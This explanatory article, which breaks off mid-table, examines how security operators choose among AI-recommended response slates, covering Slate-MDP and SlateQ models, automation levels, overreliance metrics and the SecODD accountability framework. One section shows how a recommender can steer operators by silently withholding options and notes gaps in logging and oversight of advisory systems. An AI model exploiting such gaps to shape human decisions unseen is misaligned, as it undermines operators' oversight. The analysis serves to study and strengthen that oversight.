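# How Security Operators Respond to Sets of Actions Recommended by AI

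## What a recommendation slate is and what the operator decides

A recommendation slate is a short set of candidate actions that a computer system offers a person, who may take one of them or none. Video services use slates to offer films. In computer security, the slate lists responses to a suspected attack, such as cutting a laptop off the network. The operator, who may be an analyst, a network administrator or an incident responder, decides what to do. Software can rank dozens of responses in the time an analyst needs to open the alert, but the analyst may stop checking the recommendations. No published study appears to combine live security work, a policy learned from data and a slate of several options, so the evidence has to come indirectly from laboratory tasks, simulated networks and the records of security teams at work.

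### From alert to response

Many operators work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and handles alerts. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, calls the SOC the operational focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. A SOC's work also includes threat intelligence and hunting, which means searching for intruders that alerts have missed.

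Detection software compares a stream of events, such as log-ins, opened files and connections to outside addresses, with rules or learned patterns and raises an alert when something matches. An alert proves little by itself. According to GBHackers, a trade site that repeats an older MITRE text, someone has to evaluate what the data mean before deciding whether further action is warranted. This first judgement, called triage, is whether an alert is harmless, uncertain or malicious, and whether to act.

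SOCs often split this work into tiers. Tier 1 analysts watch the alert queue, triage alerts and collect the context that Tier 2 needs for a deeper investigation. Info Nexus' *Inside a Security Operations Center*, an unsigned introduction, adds that Tier 1 analysts open and escalate tickets (the case records that follow an alert from one person to the next) and usually have two years of experience or less. If this is typical, the first person to see an AI's recommendation is often among the least experienced in the SOC.

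Four responses are enough to show what the operator has to weigh.

| Response | What it does | Cost if the alert was harmless | What can go wrong if the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the host | Cuts one machine off the network | The user loses the machine; with a shared server, so does everyone who depends on it | An intruder already on a second machine carries on, and now knows that someone has noticed |
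| Reset credentials | Cancels a password and, usually, open sessions | The user has to log in afresh; automated jobs that use the account fail | Malware still on the machine may capture the new password |
| Restore from backup | Overwrites the machine with an earlier copy | Hours of outage, and the loss of work done since the copy | The restoration wipes evidence, and the intruder returns if the way in stays open |
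| Keep watching | Leaves everything running and collects more data | Analysts' time | The intruder gains time to spread, steal or encrypt |

Some of these errors are easier to undo than others. An operator can lift an isolation in minutes but cannot take back stolen data. The disruption an action causes also depends on the machine. Isolating a receptionist's laptop is a nuisance, while isolating the server that holds a hospital's records may be worse than the intrusion.

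### Learned policies, and why they may offer several actions

Some slates come from rules that an engineer wrote and some from a language model. The formal work on slates in cyber defence mostly concerns learned policies. A learned policy is a rule, trained from data or simulation, that maps the state of a network to actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Palmer, Parry and colleagues, 2024) surveys the main way of training one, reinforcement learning, in which a program defends a simulated network against a simulated attacker. After each move, the program receives a reward, a number that might fall with every compromised machine and every hour of lost service. Over many rounds, the program shifts towards the actions that bring more reward in the long run.

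Many such methods estimate a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. An autonomous defender would execute the action with the highest value. The simplest slate system instead displays the *K* actions with the highest values, where *K* is the size of the slate, and waits for the operator's decision.

Palmer and colleagues give a practical reason for a system to recommend actions instead of taking them itself. SOC staff face so much data that they are less likely to decide in time. A recommender can sort the data and propose responses, while people stay in charge of whatever an organisation cannot, or may not, fully automate. The survey's formal model for this division of labour is the Slate-MDP, in which the system proposes a slate and something else determines which action the network receives.

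That argument for keeping a person applies equally to a single recommendation. Several options are useful partly because the defender has incomplete information. Alerts and logs reveal traces of an attacker but rarely the attacker's position, so the same evidence may fit two explanations. The action with the best average value may be only slightly better on average than another that is far better under one of those explanations. The reward is also somebody's guess at the harm an outage or a theft would do, and the operator may know facts that no sensor recorded. Palmer and colleagues list the exploitability of trained agents among the field's open problems, along with the large number of states and possible actions. An attacker who has worked out how a policy reacts can provoke the reaction he wants, but an operator who can see alternatives has some chance of choosing a different action.

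All of this rests on argument rather than measurement. Options take time to read, and a tired analyst with a long queue may just pick the first one.

### One alert, three options

A hypothetical case illustrates the steps. At nine in the morning, a sensor on a finance department laptop reports that a spreadsheet program has started a command shell, and that the shell has contacted an address not previously seen on the network. Malicious attachments and some legitimate macros both behave this way.

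An analyst opens a ticket and adds the laptop's owner and role, and any related alerts. The learned policy takes in an encoded description of the network and scores the available responses. The console lists the three with the highest scores: isolate the laptop, reset the owner's password, or keep watching with extra logging. Restoring from backup scored lower, so it does not appear. Suppose the scores correspond to a 30% chance of a real attack and the following losses, in hours of work.

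| Option | If harmless | If an attack | Expected cost at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the laptop | 4 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Reset the password | 1 | 40 | 12.7 |
| Keep watching | 0 | 100 | 30.0 |

The policy ranks isolation first, which is correct on these figures. But the analyst knows that the laptop's owner is running the monthly payroll, which is due by noon. Losing the laptop this morning would add 36 hours of disruption for other people, whether or not the attack is real. That raises the expected loss from isolation to 41.8 hours and makes the password reset, at 12.7 hours, the best option on the list. The policy calculated correctly, but its description of the network had no field for payroll.

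She can also call the owner, which is an outside option. An outside option is either doing nothing or taking an action that is not on the slate. If the owner explains that a colleague installed the macro yesterday, and the chance of an attack drops below about 1.6%, watching has the lowest expected loss of the three. Listing "keep watching" on a slate is slightly odd, because it turns inaction into a recommendation that an operator can follow or reject like any other.

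Whichever she picks, the log will probably hold one line: the time, the slate, the option chosen. It will not mention payroll.

### Where a slate sits on the scale of automation

Engineers had terms for such arrangements long before SOCs existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed a scale running from full human control to full computer control. According to a book chapter on O'Reilly's site, they did so because people at the time tended to think of a system as either automated or not. The chapter also says that people often criticize the scale for giving designers no guidance, but that it was never meant to give any.

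Most writers now cite the ten-level version in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, of which levels 2 to 5 matter here. At level 2 the computer offers all the alternatives, so the analyst in the finance laptop case would see every response her console supports. At level 3 it narrows them to a few, as in the three-option slate. At level 4 it suggests one, and at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the person approves. From level 6 up, the computer acts unless someone stops it in time, or acts without asking.

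The same level number can mean different things in different versions of the scale. On SKYbrary, an aviation-safety site, the computer at level 3 prioritises the alternatives, which describes a ranked slate. PetroWiki, an encyclopedia of petroleum engineering, prints a revised scale on which the computer at level 4 suggests several options and proposes one of them. A slate with a highlighted favourite is therefore at level 4 on PetroWiki's scale but between two levels on SKYbrary's. Describing what the operator saw is safer than quoting a level.

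A single number for the level of automation also obscures a distinction central to Parasuraman and colleagues' model, in which the designer asks which functions to automate and how far to automate each. Proposing a response and carrying it out are separate functions. On one console, clicking "isolate" cuts the laptop off at once, so a level 3 proposal comes with level 5 execution. On another, the click sends a request to the network team, which can object. The slates may be identical, but a mistaken click does far more harm on the first console.

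The level also doesn't determine how much the operator decides in practice. An analyst who always takes the first action on a slate is effectively working at level 5, even though the software still operates at level 3.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Trust is what an operator believes or reports about advice, and reliance is what the operator does with it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces this distinction through several decades of research. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, based on good expectations of someone else's actions. Overreliance is following wrong advice or handing over a decision that one should have kept. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Overtrust is the belief that can lead to overreliance. An override is an operator's decision to reject or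 replace the system's recommendation.

How much an operator relies on a system can easily differ from how much she trusts it. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. An analyst with forty open tickets may accept a recommendation she half distrusts because checking it would take twenty minutes. Another may think highly of the system but override its recommendation to isolate a server because her manager has forbidden it.

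The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) uses terms from human-factors research for the two kinds of error this bias produces. A person makes an error of commission by following incorrect advice, and an error of omission by missing a problem that the aid did not flag. An operator choosing from a slate can make both errors at once. If the laptop's intruder has already moved to a file server, and all three options concern the laptop, an operator who picks the best of them has followed inadequate advice and has also missed the move to the server.

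The effort needed to depart from a recommendation seems to matter a good deal. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system, some of which were wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they held more favourable attitudes to AI. This was not security work and nobody chose from a slate, so the size of the effect may not carry over to operators. The mechanism plausibly applies to them, since taking an option on a slate takes one click and departing from it may take a phone call, a second console and a written justification.

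Liu and Gao note that the opposite failure, underreliance (the older term is "disuse"), often follows from false alarms. The remedy for both failures is calibrated trust, or trust that matches the aid's actual reliability.

### Why an acceptance rate cannot reveal overtrust

Vendors and managers can count how often operators accept recommendations, because the software logs it. The count mixes together cases that need separating.

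| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects or ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance (error of commission) | Appropriate self-reliance |

An acceptance rate counts all accepted recommendations, whether they were right or wrong. For example, two teams might each receive 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong, and accept 90 of them. The first team accepts all the right ones and rejects all the wrong ones. The second accepts 81 of the right ones and 9 of the 10 wrong ones. Both teams report a 90% acceptance rate.

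In symbols, let *q* be the share of advice that is right, *r* the chance that an operator follows right advice, and *w* the chance that the operator follows wrong advice. The acceptance rate is then

*A* = *q r* + (1 − *q*) *w*.

Overreliance is *w*, the share of wrong advice that operators follow, but the log gives only *A*, the share of all advice they accept. Even someone who also knows *q*, the share of advice that is right, can't calculate *w* without knowing how much of the right advice operators follow. When *A* and *q* are both 0.9, for example, *w* can be anything from 0 to 1. The acceptance rate becomes informative only towards the extremes. If operators accept 95% of advice that is right 90% of the time, they must be following at least half of the wrong advice. A low acceptance rate doesn't rule out overreliance, because a team can reject plenty of good advice and still follow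 most of the bad. This is why many of the studies that Ibrahim and colleagues review measure reliance on right and wrong advice separately.

An analyst can also accept a recommendation without relying on it, as when they would have isolated the laptop anyway. To distinguish reliance from agreement, some researchers ask for a decision first, then show the advice and count how often people switch to it. This works well in a laboratory, but in a SOC it would slow every ticket. Committing to an answer first may also change how people treat the advice.

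Wrong advice also comes in two kinds, which the table combines. A false alarm is a recommendation to act against a harmless event, and a false assurance is a recommendation to leave a real attack alone. Liu and Gao tested language models rather than people as code auditors and gave them notes from an analysis tool, some of which the researchers had falsified. False assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations, while false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. The experiment doesn't show whether people have the same asymmetry, and a study of operators would have to separate the two kinds of wrong advice to detect it.

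The table is even harder to apply to slates. With three options, "followed" may mean that the operator took the first item or any item, and "right" may mean that the best action came first or that it appeared anywhere in the slate. An operator who uses the system but picks a poor option from a slate that also held the best one doesn't quite fit any cell of the table.

All of these measures also depend on knowing which action was right, and in live security work often nobody knows. If the analyst isolates the laptop and nothing more happens, she may have stopped an intruder or interrupted a harmless macro. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance by outcomes when the right answer is unknown, so that overreliance would mean relying on the system and missing the goal. This only partly solves the problem for incident response, because a breach can follow a sound decision, and a careless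 decision can do no harm for months if nobody attacks.

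## The formal model: who sets the options and who chooses

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Attention for Slate Markov Decision Processes* (Sunehag, Evans and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2015) introduced the Slate-MDP with recommendation services in mind. The Slate-MDP adds one step to the standard model behind most learned policies, and that step contains nearly all of its assumptions about the operator.

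### From a single action to a slate

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The network is in some state *s*, which might include the machines that have raised alerts, the accounts that are logged in and the services that are running. When a defender takes an action *a*, the network moves to a new state *s*′ with probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), and the defender receives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′). "Markov" means that the current state holds everything from the past that affects what happens next. The value *Q*(*s*, *a*) has the same meaning as before, usually with later rewards discounted.

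In an MDP, the agent that selects an action also carries it out. Sunehag and colleagues separate these steps. In their model, the system chooses a slate *A*, an ordered list with a fixed number of actions, and showing the list changes nothing on the network. If a console supports 20 responses and displays three at a time, the system has 1,140 possible slates, or 6,840 if the order counts.

An action-execution function, φ, then takes the state and the slate and returns one action. The network reacts to that action just as it would in the original MDP:

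*T*′(*s*, *A*, *s*′) = *T*(*s*, φ(*s*, *A*), *s*′).

The reward follows the same pattern. In a SOC, φ is the operator. People don't answer the same list in the same way every time, so the model works with probabilities: *P*(*a* | *s*, *A*) is the chance that the operator carries out action *a* after seeing slate *A* in state *s*. The system's assumption about these probabilities is its choice model. A slate is worth the average value of the actions it may lead to, weighted by those chances:

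*Q*(*s*, *A*) = Σ *P*(*a* | *s*, *A*) × *Q*(*s*, *a*).

The sum runs over every available action because the definition lets the operator choose an action outside the slate. For example, the analyst with the suspicious finance laptop can still phone its owner. The model requires only that the next state reveals which action took effect. The system can therefore determine that she reset the password, but not what would have happened if she had isolated the laptop.

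A Slate-MDP is itself an MDP whose actions are slates, so the usual training methods apply. This works because the operator is treated as part of the environment, like the network's hardware. The model doesn't include her aims or knowledge, only her choice probabilities, which could be the same for an analyst who resets the password because payroll is due and one who picks at random.

The original experiments used simulated users, not people. Sunehag and colleagues built three environments with 835, 1,597 and 13,138 actions, and used data from a real recommendation system to set how likely a user was to accept each action. The programs offered 1, 5 or 10 actions at a time, and the simulation supplied the reward, so the researchers could score every policy exactly. Programs that learned the value of whole slates did much better overall than simpler programs that scored each action separately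 and displayed the highest-scoring ones. The simpler programs couldn't learn to leave out actions that users often accepted but that were worth less than the top pick.

### When leaving the slate counts as failure

Adding up the values of thousands of actions for every candidate slate is slow. Sunehag and colleagues therefore train on an altered environment with a property they call "fatal failure", which means that an episode (one run of the process from start to finish) ends with zero reward if the executed action isn't on the slate. Off-slate actions then drop out of the sum.

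This shortcut is safe only if policies rank in the same order in the altered environment as in the real one, an assumption the paper calls Execution-Is-Best. In effect, this means a slate never does well by prompting the person to do something that isn't on it. That is probably close to true for a film service, which gains little from a viewer who ignores every suggestion. In a SOC, however, the best response may be a phone call that isn't on the slate and clears the alert in two minutes, but training would score it as the worst outcome.

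Zero is the worst score only because Sunehag and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. A security reward may instead be a penalty, such as a point lost for each hour that a machine is compromised. Ending the episode at zero would then be the best outcome, and training would favour slates that operators reject.

The paper also assumes "sequential presentation", meaning that the chance of someone picking an item doesn't depend on what is below it in the list. Combined with fatal failure, this ensures that adding an option at the bottom can't lower a slate's value, because only people who would otherwise have left would pick it. A program can then build the slate one item at a time and still reach at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible value. The test environments didn't satisfy this assumption, but the paper reports that the procedure still worked well in them.

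A lenient set allows the operator to act outside it, as the general Slate-MDP does, while a strict set forbids this. The one forerunner that Sunehag and colleagues identify used strict sets. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, had doctors in mind, who might reject software that prescribed a single treatment. Their policy gives each state a set of permitted actions, and the user must choose one of them. It values each action by assuming that the user will make the worst permitted choice at every later step:

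*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *R*(*s*, *a*) is the average immediate reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, and the minimum is over the actions permitted in *s*′. The system enlarges the sets only as long as this run of bad choices stays close to the best achievable result. It needs no choice model, because the guarantee holds whatever the user picks. But the guarantee is only as good as the model of the process, which the authors assume is known, and it leaves no room for the phone call.

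### Why cyber-defence researchers proposed the model

Palmer and colleagues proposed the Slate-MDP for human-machine teams in overloaded SOCs, where people still have to make some decisions. Their example is a network administrator managing a firewall. Each action creates or deletes a rule that specifies a permission, source address, destination address, protocol and port, so even a small network can have thousands of possible actions. When the policy detects a threat, it presents a few actions, and the administrator applies one or ignores them all.

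In their survey, Palmer and colleagues propose this arrangement but do not test it. They suggest that recommender methods such as SlateQ, described below, could serve as filters for operators, but say that someone would first have to build cyber-defence environments in Slate-MDP form. They also warn that a related method, which trains a recommender against an imitation of its user, needs further thought before anyone applies it to an adversarial game.

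That warning arguably applies to the whole approach. An ordinary MDP doesn't explicitly represent an attacker who observes the network and chooses moves, and neither does a Slate-MDP, which is built on one. The survey describes other models for attackers (Markov games, in which each player has its own actions and rewards) and for defenders who see only part of the network. A SOC has a hidden intruder, an adaptive opponent and an operator choosing from a slate, but none of the survey's seven formulations combines all three.

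### SlateQ: valuing a slate through its items

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Google and YouTube, presents SlateQ, a method for handling the large number of possible slates, or sets of recommended items. A program that learns a separate value for each slate will never encounter most of them. SlateQ learns a value for each item and calculates the slate's value from those.

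The model adds a null item to every slate to represent the operator's outside option, which is choosing none of the recommended actions. Like any other item, the null item has its own appeal and value.

SlateQ needs two assumptions:

- **Single choice.** The user takes exactly one item from the slate, which may be the null item.
- **Dependence on the selection only.** Once the user has chosen, the reward and the next state depend on the chosen item and on nothing else that was on the slate.

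Single choice lets the expected reward split into one term per item. The other assumption removes the slate from each of those terms, so the rest of the slate matters only through the probability of each choice. What remains is

*Q*(*s*, *A*) = Σ *P*(*i* | *s*, *A*) × *Q*(*s*, *i*),

where the sum covers every item *i* on the slate, including the null item, and *Q*(*s*, *i*) is the long-term value of item *i* given that the user picks it.

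In a simulation with 5,000 artificial users, 20 topics and slates of three, a method that treated each slate as a single action had to learn 1,140 values and raised total engagement by 2.2% over random slates. SlateQ raised it by 6.3% in about a sixth of the training time.

Both assumptions are harder to defend in a SOC. An analyst may well isolate the laptop and also reset the password, although the model can treat these as two consecutive decisions. The model also assigns the null item a single value in each state, but an operator who chooses nothing from the slate may have phoned the owner, unplugged the network cable or done nothing at all.

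The assumption that the outcome depends only on the selected action is more fragile, because operators know things that the recorded state leaves out. Suppose that payroll runs on half of all mornings and the state doesn't show it. Isolation is worth 10 on a quiet morning and 2 on a payroll morning, and a reset is worth 5 on either. An analyst who sees both options isolates on quiet mornings and resets on the others, for an average of 7.5. In her logs, isolation is worth 10 every time, because she picks it only on quiet mornings. SlateQ would apply that 10 to any other slate, including one where isolation is the only response. It would overrate that slate, since an analyst who accepted isolation every morning would average 6.

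### What the YouTube test showed

Ie and colleagues ran SlateQ on live YouTube traffic for three weeks. A small share of users received slates that ranked videos by their estimated effect on long-term engagement. The control group received slates from YouTube's existing system, which ranked videos by expected immediate engagement. Both systems used the same inputs and network design, and chose from hundreds of videos that an earlier filter had retrieved. Sessions in the SlateQ group had more engagement time, and the difference was statistically significant throughout.

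This is good evidence that the method works at the scale of a service with about a billion users. It is weaker evidence about slates. Both groups saw slates, and the experiment compared two ways of valuing videos, so it doesn't show whether people choose better from several options than from one. The choices also had no right answers. The experiment measured success by how long people stayed engaged, which the service could record automatically.

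An accurate choice model doesn't seem to have been critical. Ie and colleagues also trained SlateQ on the assumption that users compare all the items, then tested it on simulated users who read from the top and might stop early. The version of SlateQ later used on YouTube still beat random slates by 4.3%, compared with 5.8% when the assumption was correct. The corresponding method that optimizes short-term engagement beat random slates by 2.3% when the assumption was wrong.

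None of this carries over directly to a network under attack, because SlateQ's calculation has no term for an opponent who adapts. Viewers don't try to defeat the recommender, but an attacker who expects defenders to isolate the first machine that raises an alert can compromise a second one beforehand. The value of isolation learned from earlier incidents is then out of date.

A SOC also has much less data than YouTube, which can learn what people choose from an enormous number of visits. A SOC has a few dozen analysts at most and may see few real intrusions. An unsuitable suggestion does little harm on YouTube, but trying out poor slates to see what happens isn't acceptable in a SOC.

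### A worked example: why the best slate may leave out a favourite

Suppose a policy has scored four responses and the outside option. Each value represents an option's long-term benefit to the organisation, and each appeal figure describes how strongly the option attracts this operator. The probability that the operator chooses an option is its appeal divided by the total appeal of all available options, including the outside option. The numbers are invented.

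| Option | Value | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate | 10 | 1 |
| Restore | 8 | 1 |
| Reset | 7 | 3 |
| Monitor | 4 | 4 |
| Outside option | 2 | 2 |

For the slate {isolate, reset}, the total appeal is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. The operator isolates one time in six, resets the password three times in six and chooses something outside the slate two times in six. The slate is therefore worth (1 × 10 + 3 × 7 + 2 × 2) ÷ 6 = 5.83. The same calculation gives the values of the other slates.

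| Slate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate, restore | (10 + 8 + 4) ÷ 4 | 5.50 |
| Isolate, reset | (10 + 21 + 4) ÷ 6 | 5.83 |
| Isolate, reset, monitor | (10 + 21 + 16 + 4) ÷ 10 | 5.10 |
| Isolate, restore, reset | (10 + 8 + 21 + 4) ÷ 7 | 6.14 |

The best pair to recommend is {isolate, reset}, even though isolating and restoring are the two most valuable actions. This operator rarely chooses to restore, and when shown {isolate, restore}, she takes the outside option half the time. She takes it less often when shown {isolate, reset}, by enough to make up for the lower value of resetting.

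Adding monitor, her favourite, to the better pair lowers its value from 5.83 to 5.1. Under this choice model, an extra option raises the value of a slate only if it is worth more than the slate's current average. Monitor is worth only 4, and it lowers the average further because she is so likely to choose it. Restore, at 8, is worth more than the average. The system can therefore gain by withholding an option that the operator likes, even when the screen has room for it.

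This result depends on the monitor option taking choices from the other options in proportion to their appeal. If it attracted only operators who would otherwise have left the slate, as sequential presentation implies for the last item on a list, adding it could raise the value to as much as 6.5. A designer who doesn't know which description fits the SOC's analysts can't tell whether withholding the option helps or harms.

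The value of a slate also depends on how it is built. For the YouTube test, Ie and colleagues ranked items by appeal multiplied by value and took the top ones. In this example, that rule would select reset (21) and monitor (16), a pair worth only 4.56. They show that the rule can do arbitrarily badly in principle and give an exact method that avoids the problem.

The outside option also needs a realistic value. The optimisation formula in the SlateQ paper includes the null item's appeal but omits its value, effectively setting that value to zero. If a phone call to the laptop's owner would settle the matter, the outside option might be worth 9 instead of 2. The slate {isolate, restore} would then be worth 9.0 and {isolate, reset} only 8.17, because the operator would sometimes choose the reset over the more valuable call. A system that gave the call a value of zero would still show {isolate,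 reset}.

### Choosing the options is a form of authority

In the example, the operator is free to take any action on the slate or none, but the system changes what she is likely to do by deciding what she sees. Ie and colleagues compare choosing a slate to a shop stocking its shelves for profit while customers buy what appeals to them. They add that their own case, video recommendation, differs because a video's value reflects the user's engagement, and so some form of user satisfaction. A security system is closer to the shop, since the values of the actions on its slate reflect the organisation's estimate of harm and may have little to do with the operator's preferences.

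If monitoring really is worth 4, the network is safer without it on the list. But the analyst can't see that the system dropped it, or that it did so because she would probably have chosen it. If monitoring is worth more than 5.83 given what she knows about this morning's payroll, omitting it does harm, and only she is in a position to notice.

The operator could also monitor anyway. In the example, withholding monitor works only because she stops choosing it once it is off the list. If she instead used the outside option to monitor as often as she would have picked it from the list, the slate {isolate, reset} would be worth 5.1, the same as if monitor had been on it. The effect of withholding an option therefore depends on how hard it is to leave the slate. When leaving requires a second console and a written justification, a lenient set can work almost like a strict one.

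Several people, as well as the policy, narrow the options an analyst sees. Somebody decides which responses the software supports, and somebody else may remove some of those before training. Palmer and colleagues mention that a Cardiff University team won a cyber-defence competition after using expert knowledge to exclude actions from its program. Others write the reward and the choice model.

The model also contains no reason to have an operator. In the example, isolating the laptop automatically would earn 10, while the best slate earns 6.14. Any reason to keep an operator must come from something the figures leave out, such as this morning's payroll. A designer who takes the figures at face value will tend to see the operator's choices as a source of error.

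The Slate-MDP has no clock, so designers have to decide what happens when a slate times out. Suppose that the slate {isolate, reset} gets no reply 40% of the time. If the system then does nothing, an outcome worth 2, the slate's value falls from 5.83 to 4.3. If the system instead isolates the laptop after a delay, the value rises to 7.5. But this second design moves the console from offering a few options to acting unless someone objects, which is a much higher level on the scale of automation. Training with that default would also reward a policy most for producing slates that operators don't answer in time.

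The model also does not specify who is accountable for the result. If the analyst resets the password and the intruder stays on the machine, the log will show that she chose the reset. It may not show that restoring from backup scored higher but did not appear on her screen.

### SecODD: limits set before the alert

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, start from the question of responsibility. They adapt the "operational design domain", the set of conditions under which a self-driving car may drive itself. In their version, an organisation declares in advance which automated defensive actions are allowed. Each permission combines a type of asset, a time period, a level of data sensitivity and a response. In their example, software may isolate test machines by itself, needs two people's approval to isolate a customer-facing service, and may never cancel credentials across the whole organisation.

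The declaration can include exceptions for specified circumstances. It might temporarily allow the software to isolate production machines when there are strong signs of ransomware and fresh evidence that the defending system is intact. An organisation could also declare payroll mornings a restricted period, which would give the software the information missing from the finance laptop's policy.

SecODD distinguishes four control states. In the advisory state, which is where a slate belongs, the software proposes actions and a person approves them. In the reversible state, it acts by itself but must be able to undo the action within a set time. In the high-impact state, it takes serious actions that someone authorised beforehand, and a review must follow. In the halt state, it stops and loses most of its powers. If information about planned changes to the network is missing or out of date,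 automatic containment falls back to the advisory state.

The framework also deals with the clock. It defines an intervention probability, *P*<sub>int</sub>, as the chance that a qualified person can override the software within a set time, and estimates it from records such as acknowledgement logs and tests of the override channel. It then combines this with two other checks in a score for the organisation that deployed the software:

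*L* = α × (action outside the declared limits) + β × (1 − *P*<sub>int</sub>) + γ × (failure of a required safeguard).

Each term written in words is 1 if true and 0 if false, and policymakers set the weights. A higher score means that the deploying organisation bears more of the responsibility. Kang and colleagues present the score as a way to structure an investigation and say that it doesn't calculate damages. To divide the rest of the responsibility, they record the role, authority, duties and evidence of each party, including the software vendor and any outside company that monitors the network.

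The paper applies the framework to two invented incidents. In the first, software mistakes an approved file migration for ransomware and isolates a critical server. The evidence, the human override and the recovery all pass the audit, but the declared limits didn't account for the migration, so most of the responsibility falls on the organisation that deployed the software. In the second, clocks drift after maintenance, one-time login codes fail, and the software locks legitimate users out across the organisation. The human check also fails in this case, because the software asked for help only after it had acted. No operators took part, and the paper presents the results as an illustration of the method, not a measurement of any working SOC.

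| | Slate-MDP | Strict sets of Milani Fard and Pineau | SecODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the options? | The policy, afresh in each state | The policy, within a performance guarantee | The deploying organisation sets limits in advance |
| Who chooses? | The operator | The operator | The operator in the advisory state; the software, within limits, in the automated states |
| May the operator leave the set? | Yes, though the training variant scores it as failure | No | Yes; she can reject a proposal, override an action or halt the software |
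| What happens on a time-out? | No rule | No rule | No single rule; the override has a deadline, and the most serious actions need approval first |
| Who answers for the result? | No rule | No rule | Several parties, according to their duties and the evidence |

SecODD and the Slate-MDP could work together, with the organisation setting the outer limits and the policy choosing a slate within them. But SecODD puts software that only proposes actions in the lowest of its three tiers, which has the lightest duties. General AI rules apply there, but the full set of safeguards isn't required. This makes sense if software exercises authority only when it acts. However, choosing the options may also be a form of authority, since a policy that leaves monitoring out of every slate can influence hundreds of decisions while remaining in the lowest tier.

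The intervention probability has a related weakness. It measures whether a qualified person could have stepped in, so an analyst who approves the top item on every slate would score well on it. Kang and colleagues do insist that the person be able to understand the action as well as stop it. They also want logs to include the candidate actions and their confidence scores, but they require logging only for software that acts by itself. Extending that requirement to advisory systems, and to options the system scored but withheld, would let an investigator see which options the analyst was never offered.

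## Experiments in which people choose from a machine-made set

A Slate-MDP requires an assumption about how an operator picks from a slate. Experiments outside cybersecurity have measured how people pick by changing the size of a set, its contents, or how freely people could choose outside it. The participants were members of the public who signed up online, and they played games or did labelling exercises that a computer could score.

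### A wildfire game

The experiment closest to incident response is a firefighting game, in which early choices affect what the player faces later, much as they do when an intruder is moving through a network. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play 10 rounds each. The player sees a forest as a grid of 100 tiles, some on fire. On each turn the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire then spreads at random from the others to their neighbours, more easily where the trees are dense. A tile the player doesn't put out burns for three turns. The score is the number of healthy tiles left when the last fire dies.

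The options came from an agent that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning on 150,000 simulated games. On each turn, the agent estimates how well the game will go after each possible choice. The system rescales these estimates so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then keeps every tile within a margin ε of the best. For example, if four burning tiles have rescaled values of 1, 0.95, 0.88 and 0, the player can choose between two tiles when ε is 0.1 and among three when it is 0.15. An ε of 1 allows any tile, and an ε of 0 allows only the highest-rated one. The player therefore gets more options on turns when several tiles are rated close to the best. This is a strict set because the game fades and blocks the other tiles. The game doesn't show which of the remaining tiles the agent rates highest.

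The system also adds a small random amount to every value except the highest. Tiles near the cut-off then drop in and out of the set, so a small change in ε makes only a small change to the average score. The method for tuning ε depends on this smoothness. It splits the range from 0 to 1 into two equal intervals and runs a batch of games with ε at the midpoint of each. It then discards any interval whose average score is too far below the best, halves those that remain and repeats with larger batches. Like Milani Fard and Pineau's strict sets, which guard against the worst choices a user could make, this method needs no choice model. It adjusts the set to the choices people make in the games.

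At the best setting, close to 0.1, people using the system earned a reward 29.65% better than people playing alone and 2.31% better than the agent alone. The reward is roughly minus the number of tiles lost, so the larger figure presumably means about 30% less forest burned rather than 30% more saved. Most of that gain came from the agent, which far outperformed people playing alone. People added the 2.31% improvement over the agent. They had the same map as the agent and no extra information, but their choices among actions it rated almost equally were slightly better than its own first choice.

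That smaller figure probably overstates the gain slightly, because Straitouri and colleagues tried about 40 values of ε and picked the best from the same games that they used to measure the gain. They tested the tuning method only on results they had already collected. It found the best setting, but the run they illustrate had a budget of 30,000 games, nearly twice the number that people had played. They describe the game as a toy and say that the result may not generalise.

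### Conformal prediction: sets with a chosen hit rate

The other experiments used questions with one right answer, such as what a photograph shows. Their sets came from conformal prediction, a method that builds sets containing the right answer at a chosen rate, called the coverage.

Suppose a classifier assigns each alert to one of three causes, and the SOC wants 80% coverage. The SOC takes nine past alerts that have known causes and were not in the classifier's training data. For each alert, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true cause, so a high score means that the true cause got a low probability. In ascending order, the nine scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. The cut-off is the score in position 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, which is 0.70. For a new alert, the set includes every cause whose score is 0.70 or less, meaning every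 cause with a probability of at least 30%.

| New alert | Attack | Legitimate macro | Faulty update | Resulting set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 10% | 5% | Attack |
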